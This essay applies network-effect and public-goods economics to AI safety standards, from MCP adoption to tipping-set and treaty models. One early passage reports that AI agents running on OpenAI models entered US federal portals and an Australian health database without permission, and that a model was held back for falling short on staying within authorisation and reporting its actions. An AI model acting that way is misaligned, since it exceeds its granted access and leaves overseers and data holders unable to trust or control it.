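# Whether AI safety standards have network effects or only compliance costs

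## Background: standards, network effects and compliance costs

A standard is a published specification that many parties can follow. It may describe an interface between machines, a measurement method, a report format, or a practice that everyone who accepts the standard must follow. Companies, standards bodies and governments are now writing standards for artificial intelligence (AI). *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) made an early case that such standards could work across borders where national rules fall short. They can do so only if many parties adopt them, and some standards spread far more easily than others. An adopter, the party that decides whether to follow a standard, may be a company or a state.

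Some protocols let one company's AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, use another company's tools. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, a model without tools can only list the steps, and the user has to open the calendar, find the document and send the email. The model also has no access to the results, so its output about them is guesswork. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting AI applications to outside systems, and Google followed with the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) for agents that delegate tasks to one another. A company that sells a calendar or a database can adopt MCP to open its product to every agent that uses the protocol. A company that builds agents gains access to every tool that other companies have already connected. No law requires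 companies to adopt MCP, yet according to the blog post *Ungovernable By Definition*, OpenAI in the United States and Huawei and Alibaba in China all launched agent platforms with it in September 2026. A state has less to decide here, because it can either use the protocol in its own agencies or leave the matter to its companies.

It is harder to persuade developers to accept a duty to delay a dangerous model. In late September 2026 OpenAI called off the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had not quite met the bar for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*. OpenAI acted voluntarily and had its own reasons, since agents running on its models had already entered US federal portals and an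 Australian health database without permission. If a standard made such delays a duty for every developer, a developer that complied would lose sales and perhaps its lead, while many of the people it protected would have no dealings with it. If its rivals also complied, the world would become safer, but the developer would benefit from that whether or not it held back its own model.

A state that imposes such a duty faces the same problem internationally, because the duty slows its own industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that countries may face a trade-off between speed and safety, particularly if they believe others are not adopting comparable measures.

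### Four kinds of standard and who writes them

An interface standard, such as MCP, specifies how two systems connect, so that their makers don't need a special arrangement for each pair. A measurement method specifies how to measure something, so that two parties get comparable results. An AI example would be a shared procedure for testing how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. A reporting format specifies what a report contains, such as the fields a company fills in after its AI system has caused harm, so that reports from many companies can be added up. A required practice specifies what the adopter must do, such as run a risk-management process or withhold a model that fails a test.

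A required practice is a safety obligation if it mainly benefits others, but many required practices do not meet this definition. A company that follows ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information security, mainly protects its own data. By Cihon's count, companies in nearly 160 countries had adopted the standard.

Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, uses a similar list, with separate entries for terminology, process and management, measurement, product testing, and interfaces. Fort then merges measurement with testing because the two overlap so much for advanced AI. Reporting formats have no entry. They fall between terminology (companies must mean the same thing by "incident") and process (someone must file the report). A standard's category doesn't determine how it will spread. A measurement method, for example, can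 be a convenience or a burden, depending on who relies on the result.

Long-established bodies do much of the formal work on AI standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) operate through national standards bodies and share a subcommittee for AI, SC 42. By March 2024 it had issued 17 standards and reports and had 27 more in progress, according to *Small Yards, Big Tents* (Kerry 2024). The IEEE, a professional organisation for engineers, wrote the standards for Ethernet and Wi-Fi and has about 20 on AI and machine learning. Fort points out that the IEEE's participants come disproportionately from the United States, and that ISO and IEC typically revise a standard only every five years, which is a long time in AI.

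Industry foundations are a newer way to promote standards. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which promotes MCP and other open standards for agents, reported 305 member organisations less than a year after its launch in December 2025. China's Ant Group and the Royal Bank of Canada were among the latest to join. Membership shows interest, but members may still use other standards.

Kerry describes three ways governments take part in setting standards. In the American system, industry leads and the government mostly convenes. In the European one, the European Commission can request standards that override those of the member states. In the Chinese one, state agencies organise companies to do the drafting. Fort would add the AI safety institutes, the state bodies that several countries have set up to study and test advanced models. Standards are usually voluntary until a law refers to them,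 whoever writes them.

Kerry also says the main test of a standard's quality is market adoption. That seems fair for a plug or a protocol, because its users suffer if it is bad. But companies adopt what is profitable for them, so adoption is a poor test of a duty to protect third parties.

### Direct and indirect network effects

A telephone becomes more useful to its owner as more people get one. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, used this example for what economists call a direct network effect, in which users gain because they can reach one another. Their example of an indirect effect is the personal computer. Even if its owner never exchanges a file with another owner, more owners make a larger market for software, which attracts more programs. Similarly, foreign carmakers at first sold fewer cars because buyers knew that their service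 networks were thin.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has both direct and indirect network effects. An agent can use a tool directly because both follow the protocol, and as the number of agents grows, other companies have a reason to connect their tools.

A standard has a network effect when the gain from adopting it, compared with staying out, rises with the number of other adopters because adopters can use or rely on one another's adoption. Telephones have a network effect because someone without one cannot ring the neighbours, however many of them have one. The comparison with staying out matters because some benefits also reach those who don't adopt. If several AI developers guard their models better against theft, for example, a careless developer is also safer, because thieves have fewer dangerous models to misuse. This benefit grows with every careful developer, but it is not a network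 effect, because it gives the careless one no more reason to join than before.

A product or standard with network effects can still fail, because buyers have to guess how many others will adopt it. In Katz and Shapiro's model, these guesses can be self-fulfilling. If consumers expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate. By the same logic, a standard can stall because everyone expects it to, even if they would all gain from it.

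Not every company wants a common standard. Katz and Shapiro found that companies with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even where it would make society better off, while companies with small networks or weak reputations tend to favour it, sometimes even where it would make society worse off. Network effects can therefore lead companies to adopt rival standards as well as a common one.

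Some economists, including Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, think their colleagues have made too much of network effects. They accept that a product can improve as more people use it, but deny that this alone amounts to a market failure. When growth in the number of computer users makes software cheaper, buyers gain through lower prices, as they do in many ordinary markets. Where users affect one another directly, the owner of a network can often take the effect into account, or the parties can deal with it by contract. This argument concerns whether governments should step in, and it is compatible with the claim that adoption encourages further adoption. If anything, it strengthens the case for leaving interface standards to the companies that use them.

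### Compliance costs, public goods and free riding

Even an interface standard imposes compliance costs. Katz and Shapiro list the expense of designing a compatible product, negotiating over the standard and bringing the new product to market. Safety standards can add heavier costs, such as a delayed release, the disclosure of secrets or a less capable model. Compliance costs can be large. Certification under ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, can cost upwards of $100,000 per facility, according to Cihon. A company will still accept such costs if it gets enough in return, but most of the benefit of meeting a safety obligation goes to others.

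A public good is a benefit that reaches everyone, including those who did not help to pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives national defence and environmental protection as examples. AI safety research is somewhat similar, because one developer bears the initial cost and others can use much of what it learns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a joint programme of such research as essentially a public good.

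The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains why people free ride on public goods. If others provide the good, a person gets it without contributing, and if they don't, that person's contribution won't bring it about, so either way the person does better to keep their money. When many people reason like this, all of them may end up worse off than if all had paid. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI companies, each of which gains when competitors improve their security but would rather avoid the expense itself.

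Companies can also neglect safety even when they aren't reacting to rivals. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of another person without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that costs the developer nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a typical market failure.

Some developers may pay for safety even if nobody forces them to. David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow, because each sees that the project fails if he drops out, but a thousand people cannot. The encyclopedia says more generally that free riding gets worse in very large groups and where nobody watches who contributes. There are few leading AI developers, so their situation is closer to that of Hume's two neighbours. But they compete with each other, and they can't see much of what their rivals do before a release.

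Some safety spending also pays for itself. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others compete to sell products that use it. Competition generally pushes the sellers to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because it does not collect the full value of the safety it adds. These results are theoretical and not based on company data, but they suggest that underspending will be worst among developers of the underlying models, the companies that a duty to delay a dangerous model would bind.

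### Companies and states as adopters

Whether a problem involves free riding can depend on who the actors are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of climate change, which is a free-rider problem among nations because all of them will end up worse off than if all had cut their emissions. It seems not to be one among individuals, because people who are old and rich today leave most of the harm to the young and the poor and are not worse off themselves.

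An AI safety standard, such as a duty to withhold dangerous models, may be worth having for a state even when it is a loss for the company that must obey it. The company considers its revenue, costs and legal risks, while a government also has reason to consider harm to its citizens. The state's gain is limited, however, because part of the benefit goes to people abroad. If other states impose no such duty, their developers may also pull ahead while the danger remains.

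A company can also be readier than its government to adopt a standard. Barrett and Yang (1999), in *Rational Incompatibility with International Product Standards*, modelled a country whose companies already sell an older technology when an international standard arrives. The companies have reason to keep the old design, because new buyers value products that work with the ones already in use. A government that cares about welfare has a further reason, because it also counts the interests of existing owners, who would be left with incompatible products after a change. It may therefore value the departure from the standard more than the companies do, and may even write the old design into regulation. Barrett and Yang cite a 1989 count in which only 17 of roughly 89,000 standards recognised in the United States had international origins. The count is old and does not show why the others were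 domestic, but it gives some reason to doubt that international standards spread among states merely because they exist.

States, unlike companies, can also change what adoption is worth to others by subsidising a practice, buying only from suppliers that follow it, or fining those that do not. Cihon separates "network standards", which may need an institution to set them up but not to police them, from "enforced standards", such as limits on pollution, which each polluter would do better to ignore. A standard with strong network effects may reach nearly everyone once enough companies have joined, so the main task for its supporters is to release a good design early. A costly duty needs payment, law or sanctions for as long as companies gain by breaking it. Cihon expects the hardest case to be a safety practice for basic AI research, which is far removed from ordinary market transactions.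 If a government merely publishes a duty to delay dangerous models and waits for companies to adopt it as they adopted MCP, the companies most likely to volunteer are those that would have been careful anyway.

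## How to test whether a standard gains value as others adopt it

If adopters of a standard do better as more parties join them, the standard may have a network effect, or it may only provide a public good. For example, when an AI company guards its models against theft, its rivals benefit whether or not they guard their own.

A company can decide whether to adopt a standard, but not how many others do. The test should therefore hold the number of other adopters fixed and compare what the company gets by adopting with what it would get by staying out. If the standard has a network effect, this difference grows as more companies adopt.

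### A model of the gain from adopting

The following model illustrates the comparison with made-up numbers. Each company that adopts the standard creates a benefit of 1 for every other company. If n others have adopted, a company that joins them gets the full benefit of n. It also gets a stand-alone benefit, a, which is what the standard would be worth to it if nobody else adopted, and pays a compliance cost, c. A company that stays out pays nothing but misses a share of the benefit that adopters create. This reserved share, s, ranges from 0, where outsiders get all of that benefit, to 1, where they get none.

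The adopter's payoff is a + n − c and the outsider's is (1 − s)·n. Subtracting the outsider's payoff from the adopter's gives:

net gain from adopting = a + s·n − c

A telephone network has a reserved share of 1, while that of protection against model theft is near 0.

Suppose ten companies face a standard with no stand-alone benefit (a = 0) and a cost of 4. Their payoffs are as follows.

| Other adopters | Adopting | Staying out, s = 1 | Staying out, s = 0.5 | Staying out, s = 0 |
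|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 9 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 9 |

The reserved share, s, changes only the payoff from staying out, so you could not tell these cases apart by surveying adopters. At s = 1, a company breaks even by adopting when four others have adopted and gains when five have, so critical mass is five others. At s = 0.5, it breaks even with eight others and gains only if all nine have adopted. Below s = 4/9, even nine others are too few, because 9s is less than the cost of 4. Nobody adopts, although each company would get 5 if all ten did and gets nothing if none does.

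If a standard has no stand-alone benefit, the break-even number of other adopters is c/s, its cost divided by its reserved share. Halving the cost therefore lowers that number as much as doubling the reserved share. At s = 0.5, cutting the cost from 4 to 2 lowers the break-even number from eight to four, and critical mass from nine others to five.

### Three classes of standard

A company will adopt a standard even if nobody else does when the benefit of adopting it alone exceeds the cost of complying. Many companies may reach this conclusion independently, so wide adoption is weak evidence of a network effect. ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, may owe much of its spread to such separate decisions.

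A standard can tip from no adoption to full adoption if a company would lose by adopting alone but gain by adopting once all the others had. Let a be the benefit of adopting alone, s the added benefit from each other adopter, and c the cost of adopting. With N companies, the standard can tip when a < c < a + s·(N − 1). Adoption can then settle at nobody or at everybody, because no company wants to be the only adopter or the only holdout. Supporters have to get enough companies to adopt together, or convince each of them that the others will.

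A standard needs enforcement if a + s·(N − 1) is less than c. Even a company whose rivals have all adopted the standard then does better by staying out, unless a law, payment or penalty changes its payoff. Enforcement can make all the companies better off, as it would in the example with s below 4/9. If the cost is higher than all the benefits the companies could give one another, enforcement makes them worse off, and only the benefit to other people can justify it.

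A standard can have a network effect and still need enforcement. At s = 0.25, each adopter raises the next company's gain by 0.25, so in an industry of ten companies, the nine others add only 2.25 against a cost of 4. In an industry of eighteen, the seventeen others would add 4.25, and adoption could become self-sustaining. There are few leading AI developers, so a weak network effect among them may never outweigh the cost of adopting.

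### Increasing differences and tipping sets

Heal and Kunreuther (2010), in *Social Reinforcement*, worked out a general condition for tipping. They came to the problem through airline security, where one airline's precautions are worth more to it if other airlines take them too. In their model each party chooses 1 (join) or 0 (stay out), and u is its payoff. S is a list of the others' choices, and S′ is the same list with at least one more of them joining. The condition, which they call uniform strict increasing differences, is that for some fixed ε greater than 0:

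u(1, S′) − u(0, S′) ≥ ε + u(1, S) − u(0, S)

Whenever another party joins, the net gain from joining rises by at least ε. In the illustrative model, ε equals s. The condition holds if outsiders miss some of the benefit and fails for a pure public good.

Heal and Kunreuther also assume that everyone staying out and everyone joining are both Nash equilibria, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their own choice alone. Under these assumptions they prove that, with enough parties, some group that leaves out at least two of them can bring in all the rest. The smallest such group is a tipping set. Ten companies are not enough in the example with s = 0.5, where nine must join before the tenth will.

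Heal and Kunreuther's first example has ten parties. Staying out is worth 0.5, and joining is worth the number of other joiners. If everyone is out, a party that joins alone gets 0 instead of 0.5, so nobody moves. If one party joins anyway, joining is worth 1 to each of the others, and they all follow. Any single party is therefore a tipping set. When they raise the value of staying out to 4, tipping takes five parties. This second version is the illustrative model with s = 1.

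One founder still has to go first, and in the example it loses 0.5 until the others respond. In a game played only once, it has no reason to accept that loss. Over several rounds it may, because with nine partners it will get 9 instead of 0.5. A single payment from a sponsor would also be enough to get it to start.

The second example does not work as printed. Party number i gets 0.91 times i by staying out, so party 1 gets 0.91 and party 10 gets 9.1. Joining is again worth the number of other joiners. According to Heal and Kunreuther, party 10 can bring in everyone by joining. Party 1 then follows because it gets 1 by joining and 0.91 by staying out, party 2 follows because it gets 2 rather than 1.82, and so on up to party 9. But party 10 now gets 9 from its nine partners and could get 9.1 by leaving. If it leaves, party 9 would get 8 by staying in and 8.19 by leaving, so it leaves too,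 and eventually so does everyone else. Universal joining is therefore not an equilibrium, though the article calls it one while also noting that party 10 prefers the outcome in which everyone stays out. Keeping everyone in would require paying party 10 slightly more than 0.1 in every round.

The error is small, and a multiplier of 0.89 would make universal joining stable, although party 9 could then start the cascade too. But the corrected calculation shows that one party with a good alternative can undo the whole standard. An analyst who considers only a typical company would miss this, because the ten parties get on average about 5 outside the standard and 9 inside, which looks safe.

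Heal and Kunreuther show that a tipping set consists of the parties whose joining most raises the others' gain, provided each party's joining raises that gain by the same amount for everyone. For an AI protocol, these might be the companies with the most users or the most popular tools, and ten small companies might not be able to replace one of them.

Models of this kind have some experimental support. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* describes a large laboratory experiment in which participants weighed the benefit of leaving a norm against the penalty for differing from the others. A threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96% of the experimental societies. When participants set the penalty themselves, they set it too high and kept harmful norms going. A large penalty for not adopting a standard can therefore preserve a bad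 standard as well as spread a good one. Companies have to guess at payoffs that an experimenter can control, so the model would probably predict their behaviour less well.

Heal and Kunreuther (2012), in *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, apply the test to states. They assume that lower emissions benefit every country equally, whether or not it has joined a treaty. This benefit cancels out when they compare the payoffs of joining and staying out, so a treaty can tip only through costs. Tipping requires three conditions. First, the cost of joining must fall as more states join, perhaps because they share the expense of new technology. Second, staying out must have a cost that stays constant or rises, such as a tariff on the holdout's goods. Third, once enough states have joined, staying out must cost more than joining.

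Heal and Kunreuther count lost competitiveness among the costs that fall as others adopt a standard, because an expensive rule hurts a state less if its competitors follow it too. This is doubtful, because a state that stays out while all its competitors join may win more business than ever, so the advantage of staying out could grow. An AI developer deciding whether to delay a model faces a similar choice. If all its rivals delay theirs, its own delay does less damage to its position, but being the only company to release could be very profitable.

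The chapter also suggests a way to rule out a proposed tipping set. The European Union had already adopted climate policies and urged others to do the same. Because not all of them had followed, Heal and Kunreuther concluded that the EU was not a tipping set by itself, though it might be part of one.

### Voluntary action, enforcement and coordination among states

In a 2016 article, Scott Barrett of Columbia University compared several kinds of environmental treaty and argued that states struggle to cooperate voluntarily and to enforce agreements, but find it relatively easy to coordinate. Course slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) set out the article's models under the same title, *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*.

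The starting point is a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. Each of N countries decides whether to cut its pollution. Cutting costs the country 1 and brings a benefit of b to every country, including itself. Barrett assumes that b is less than 1 but that bN is more than 1, so a country that cuts is worse off even though the world as a whole benefits. The country's net gain from cutting is b − 1, which is negative however many others cut. In the illustrative model's terms, a = b, c = 1 and s = 0.

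Barrett then lets countries sign a treaty. They first decide whether to join, then the signatories decide whether to cut, and then the outsiders decide whether to cut. Cutting benefits the signatories as a group only if there are more than 1/b of them. In equilibrium, just enough countries join to pass this number, and the rest free ride. Suppose there are ten countries and b is 0.3. Four countries join and get 0.2 each, while the six outsiders get 1.2 each. None of the four wants to leave, because the other three would then stop cutting, but each would rather be an outsider. The total gain is 8, compared with 20 if all ten cut.

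More countries join if b is smaller, but then they have less to gain. At b = 0.15, the treaty attracts seven members, but full cooperation would bring the ten countries a combined gain of only 5. Barrett's treaty model therefore gives little reason for optimism about voluntary agreements that provide a public good. An agreement may attract many members precisely when it does little for them, so wide participation is a poor measure of success.

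Smallpox eradication had a different structure. A country could vaccinate enough people to eliminate the disease at home, or it could do less and live with it. In Barrett's model, doing less is worth β to a country. While the disease survives elsewhere, eliminating it at home is worth a smaller amount, α. If every country eliminates it, each gains a further D, and α + D > β. A country therefore wants to eliminate smallpox only if all the others do, so the critical mass is every other country.

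Eradication is a public good, but no country can free-ride on it, because a country that keeps the disease prevents eradication and so itself loses D. Judging a standard therefore requires checking both whether its benefit is a public good and whether that benefit survives when one party stays out. Most of the benefit of protection against model theft would survive. If a single careless developer could cause the disaster that everyone else had paid to prevent, the choice to adopt a standard could be more like the choice countries faced over smallpox.

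Coordination was difficult even with smallpox. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, notes that some countries could not eliminate the disease without help from others. Paying for that help proved difficult, although the benefits of eradication to the world were more than 400 times the costs. According to slides from Ruhr University Bochum, uncertainty about where the threshold for a catastrophe lies can also turn a coordination game back into one in which countries are tempted to do too little.

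Barrett's last model adds a ban on trade between members and non-members, as in the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. Both groups lose the gains from trading with each other. Each new member therefore makes joining more attractive, because members have one more country to trade with and outsiders have one fewer. The environmental benefit created by the other members still doesn't affect the choice, because a country receives it whether or not it joins.

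Suppose again that there are ten countries and b is 0.3, and that trade with each partner is worth 0.2. With six other members, a country that joins loses 0.7 on the environmental side and gains 0.6 from trade, so it stays out. With seven, it gains 1 from trade, so it joins. If trade were worth only 0.05 per partner, the ban would never bring in a reluctant country, even if the other nine had all joined. Consistent with this, *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) finds that linking trade to a public good produces a coordination game at best. A ban also hurts the first members, who would lose nearly all their trading partners, so it makes sense to start it only after enough countries have joined.

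Barrett (2005) concludes in *Environment and Statecraft* that a treaty must give states an incentive to behave differently, because telling them what to do is not enough. In the illustrative model, a trade ban does this by raising the reserved share. The same approach could turn some AI safety duties from standards that need enforcement into standards that can tip. But members would need to have something outsiders want and be willing to withhold it.

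### Agreement on having a standard, disagreement on which

Companies and states often choose between rival standards, whereas the discussion so far has considered only whether to adopt a standard or stay out. They can all want a common standard but disagree about which one. In *The Paris Agreement*, Barrett calls the international system "very good" at coordination, but it may be less good at it when the parties prefer different standards.

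An industry can stay split between two standards even when the network effect is strong. Suppose ten companies choose between standards A and B, and five prefer each. A company gets 1 point for every other company on its standard and 2 more for using the one it prefers. If all of them use their preferred standard, each has four partners and gets 6 points. A company that switched would have five partners but lose the 2 points for its preference, leaving it with 5, so none switches. All ten would be better off on the same standard, where those that prefer it would get 11 points and the others 9.

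In *All or Nothing*, Urpelainen (2009) describes this problem among states. Nearly all of them want international standards because of the gains from trade, but each wants its own domestic standard to become the international one. That would save it the cost of adjusting and give its producers an advantage over foreign ones. A state may use threats to impose its standard, which is costly, or the states may agree on a weak compromise that works less well than either original standard.

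Compromise is hard because two technical designs often cannot be blended. In one of Urpelainen's examples, getting everything is worth 1 to a state, but an equal split is worth only a quarter to each of two states. A coin toss would give each an expected payoff of a half, but the loser would have to accept the result. States can also compensate the losing side with money or with concessions on another issue. In the example with ten companies, if those that prefer A each paid 1 to a company that prefers B, everyone would get 10.

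Urpelainen recommends that countries coordinate early, because domestic rules become more expensive to change as companies and regulators build around them. The evidence is a case study of chemical testing in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Its members agreed to accept one another's test data, but not the notifications that companies submit on manufacturing and marketing chemicals. Urpelainen attributes the difference to how far national systems had already become incompatible. A single field cannot establish a general rule, but the explanation is plausible for AI, where many national rules are still new.

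### The test in five steps

Applied to a proposed AI standard, the test goes as follows.

1. Name the adopter. Say whether it is a company or a state, and do the sum separately for parties in very different positions. It is especially important to include the party that would do best outside, because its departure may cause others to leave.

2. List the benefits to that adopter. Separate what it would get if nobody else adopted from what depends on the others. Benefits to the public may be a good reason for a government to require the standard, but they do not belong in a company's sum unless the company receives something for them.

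3. For each benefit that depends on other adopters, ask who is excluded from it. If outsiders can read the same data or enjoy the same safety, the benefit drops out of the comparison. If one holdout would destroy the benefit for everyone, including itself, count it as a reason to adopt, but only where all the others have adopted.

4. Estimate the cost, including delay, lost secrecy and lost capability as well as money. Lost sales should be measured against what the adopter would earn by staying out while the same number of others complied. If there is a rival standard, compare adoption with joining the rival as well as with having no standard.

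5. Find the critical mass. If the stand-alone benefit exceeds the cost, it is zero. Otherwise, look for the number of other adopters at which adopting begins to pay, and check that this many parties exist and that some group has a reason to start. Repeat the sum with higher and lower estimates, because the answer can change abruptly. With ten companies, no stand-alone benefit and a reserved share of 0.5, a cost of 3 puts critical mass at seven others, and at a cost of 5 the standard cannot spread without enforcement.

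## Other reasons why a standard spreads

A standard can become common without having a network effect. The first adopters may have paid to develop the technology, or complying may hurt a company less once its rivals comply too. A large market may shut out anyone who does not comply, or the law may require the standard. Counting adopters is therefore not enough to show a network effect, even though estimating what each adopter would gain or lose is often difficult.

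Supporters of a standard need to know which of these causes is spreading it, because they have to pay for research only once, but a market must stay closed to non-compliers for as long as complying costs money. Unleaded petrol, the Montreal Protocol and a rule on ballast tanks in oil tankers all spread widely, each through a different mixture of causes.

### Shared development costs

The switch to unleaded petrol involved three one-off costs, according to Heal and Kunreuther: finding a new additive to replace lead, converting refineries and modifying car engines. The United States switched first, and it found the additive and worked out how engines had to change. Other countries then had to pay only to convert their refineries. Japanese and European carmakers exported so many cars to the United States that they had to build engines for unleaded fuel as soon as it switched.

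Germany switched to unleaded petrol before Italy, and many wealthy Germans drove to Italy on holiday. Italian refineries and filling stations therefore adapted to unleaded petrol several years before Italy formally adopted it, so adoption probably cost the country very little. Heal and Kunreuther acknowledge that there are no formal studies of this.

Unleaded fuel spread for several reasons, although the episode has been presented as one country tipping the rest of the world. The United States had already paid to develop the additive. Exporting carmakers changed their engines to keep access to the American market. The Italian filling stations come closest to a network effect, though an indirect one, because more cars that need unleaded fuel make it worth selling, and more pumps make those cars more useful.

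A development cost can meet the condition of increasing differences, since joining becomes cheaper after others have joined. But later adopters still benefit from the earlier ones' research if the earlier ones drop the standard. If the United States had gone back to leaded petrol, Germany could still have used the additive. A telephone, by contrast, becomes less useful if other people give theirs up.

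Countries can also split a development cost, but the saving from each new member soon becomes small. If the cost is 20 and members share it equally, the second member lowers the first one's share from 20 to 10, but the tenth lowers each existing member's share only from about 2.2 to 2. Sharing can therefore help a small group get started but does little to attract the last holdouts.

Early adopters also made solar power cheaper. In January 2011, Heal and Kunreuther reported that the cost of panels had fallen from $8 per watt to under $2 in two years, and they credited European clean-energy policies and large new Chinese factories. Cheaper panels make it easier to meet the terms of a climate treaty, but a country can buy them without joining, so the spread of solar power would not show that a treaty was attracting members. Similarly, an AI company that publishes a good testing tool lowers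 the cost of testing for every later developer, but a developer whose model fails the test still loses the same sales.

### Less disadvantage once rivals comply

A costly duty may hurt a company less once its competitors bear the same cost, but it may still leave the company worse off even when all of them have accepted it.

Suppose ten AI developers face a safety duty that would cost any of them 6 if it complied alone, mostly in lost sales. Each rival that complies lowers this cost by 0.5, and the duty itself doesn't benefit the developer. The last column adds a penalty of 2 for not complying.

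| Complying rivals | Cost of complying | Net gain from adopting | Net gain with a penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −6 | −4 |
| 4 | 4 | −4 | −2 |
| 8 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 9 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

Even when all nine rivals comply, complying costs a developer 1.5, so none does it voluntarily. With the penalty, a developer complies only if all nine others already have. Any penalty above 1.5 would sustain universal compliance, but getting the first developer to comply alone would take a penalty above 6. Falling costs therefore reduce the penalty needed but don't remove the need for one. Heal and Kunreuther's conditions for tipping are consistent with this, because they require that staying out eventually costs more than joining.

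Climate policy suggests that applying a standard equally to all competitors is not enough to make it spread. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, recalls that in 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon and energy tax on condition that the other OECD countries adopted it too. They refused, and the Community dropped the idea. Before the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that set emission limits for rich countries, Europe offered to cut emissions by 15% if the others did the same, but eventually agreed to 8%. The other governments may have had several reasons to refuse, but the prospect of their competitors bearing the same burden did not persuade them.

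The disadvantage is still real. After the United States announced that it would not ratify Kyoto, Canada and Japan worried that carbon-intensive industry would move abroad. They made their ratification conditional on generous credit for natural carbon sinks such as forests.

### Access to a large market

Oil tankers used to fill some of their empty cargo tanks with seawater as ballast, wash out the others, and discharge the oily water before reaching port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates that this released about 400 tons of oil on an average voyage and a million tons or more a year in total.

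Governments spent decades trying to limit these discharges. According to Barrett, a 1926 conference reached an agreement that was never signed, and one negotiated in 1935 never entered into force. A 1954 treaty did, but nobody could enforce it, so it made little difference even after two rounds of amendments. In the 1970s governments turned to regulating equipment. MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, entered into force in 1983. It still limited discharges, but it also required large new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep seawater out of the cargo tanks.

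The separate tanks cost $5 million per ship and another $1,500 per voyage, and Mitchell says they brought the owner no economic benefit. Most shipping states objected but gave in, largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. Yet Mitchell found in *Regime design matters* (1994) that compliance with the equipment rule was far higher than with the discharge limits.

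Inspection explains the difference better than cost does. Careful handling of the oily water could save $17,000 of oil per voyage, though some of that presumably went to the cargo's owner rather than the ship's. Aircraft and naval vessels had to catch many illegal discharges at sea, and in some cases only the state where the tanker was registered could prosecute. An inspector in any port can see whether a ship has the right tanks, and the port state can detain a ship that lacks them. In another article of the same year, Mitchell (1994) wrote that the rules "coerced compliance by preventing most violations".

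Barrett and Dannenberg credit MARPOL's success both to "strong network externalities" and to coastal states' incentive to keep non-complying tankers out of their ports. For shipowners, access to ports seems to have been nearly the whole reason to comply. A tanker with separate ballast tanks carries oil no better when other tankers have them too. Its owner only has to compare the cost of the tanks with the value of the ports that would turn the ship away without them. If a tanker earned $50 million over its life (an invented figure), tanks costing $5 million would pay for themselves if the ports requiring them accounted for more than a tenth of those earnings, whatever other owners did.

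One large importer might be enough to make a standard spread. The U.S. Coast Guard had a ballast rule for new tankers above 70,000 deadweight tons (a measure of how much a ship can carry), and it assessed a plan to extend the rule to foreign tankers carrying oil to or from American ports. The U.S. Code now requires separate ballast tanks on new crude oil tankers of at least 20,000 deadweight tons.

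Barrett's interpretation works better for the port states. As more of them bar ships without the tanks, more owners install the tanks. The next port state then risks less by doing the same, because plenty of complying tankers can still deliver its oil. States therefore do rely on one another's adoption, but the effect would disappear if ports stopped turning ships away. Barrett's proposed standard for hydrogen-powered container ships has a clearer network effect, because those ships could refuel only at ports that supplied hydrogen.

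### The Montreal Protocol and the risks of trade threats

In 1987, 23 countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other ozone-depleting chemicals by the end of the century. By August 2010, 196 countries had signed. Heal and Kunreuther emphasize the role of Du Pont, the largest CFC producer, which developed a technology that made it profitable for the company to accept the elimination of CFCs. The United States then signed, and many other countries followed.

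Barrett agrees that conditions were unusually favourable. Ozone depletion harmed every country, substitutes cost little compared with the damage, and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to sell the replacements. But he gives much of the credit to the treaty's incentives. Rich countries compensated poor ones for the cost of complying through a fund that had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. Members also threatened to stop trading CFCs and products containing them with non-members. They never had to carry out the threat. It was credible because a trade ban would have kept production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

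If the CFC substitutes alone had made joining the treaty worthwhile for everyone, rich countries would have had little reason to offer payments and threaten a trade ban as well. Barrett and Dannenberg also cite the economist Ulrich Wagner, who found that early adoption by some countries led others to adopt because of the trade restriction. Adoption could therefore reach a tipping point, but only because negotiators had designed the treaty that way, since a refrigerator without CFCs works no better when a neighboring country bans them too.

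Trade threats can also fail. The economist William Nordhaus has shown that a club of countries with a common carbon tax could attract members by putting tariffs on outsiders' goods, but he assumed that outsiders would promise not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that anyone would keep such a promise, so in their study they let outsiders impose tariffs in return.

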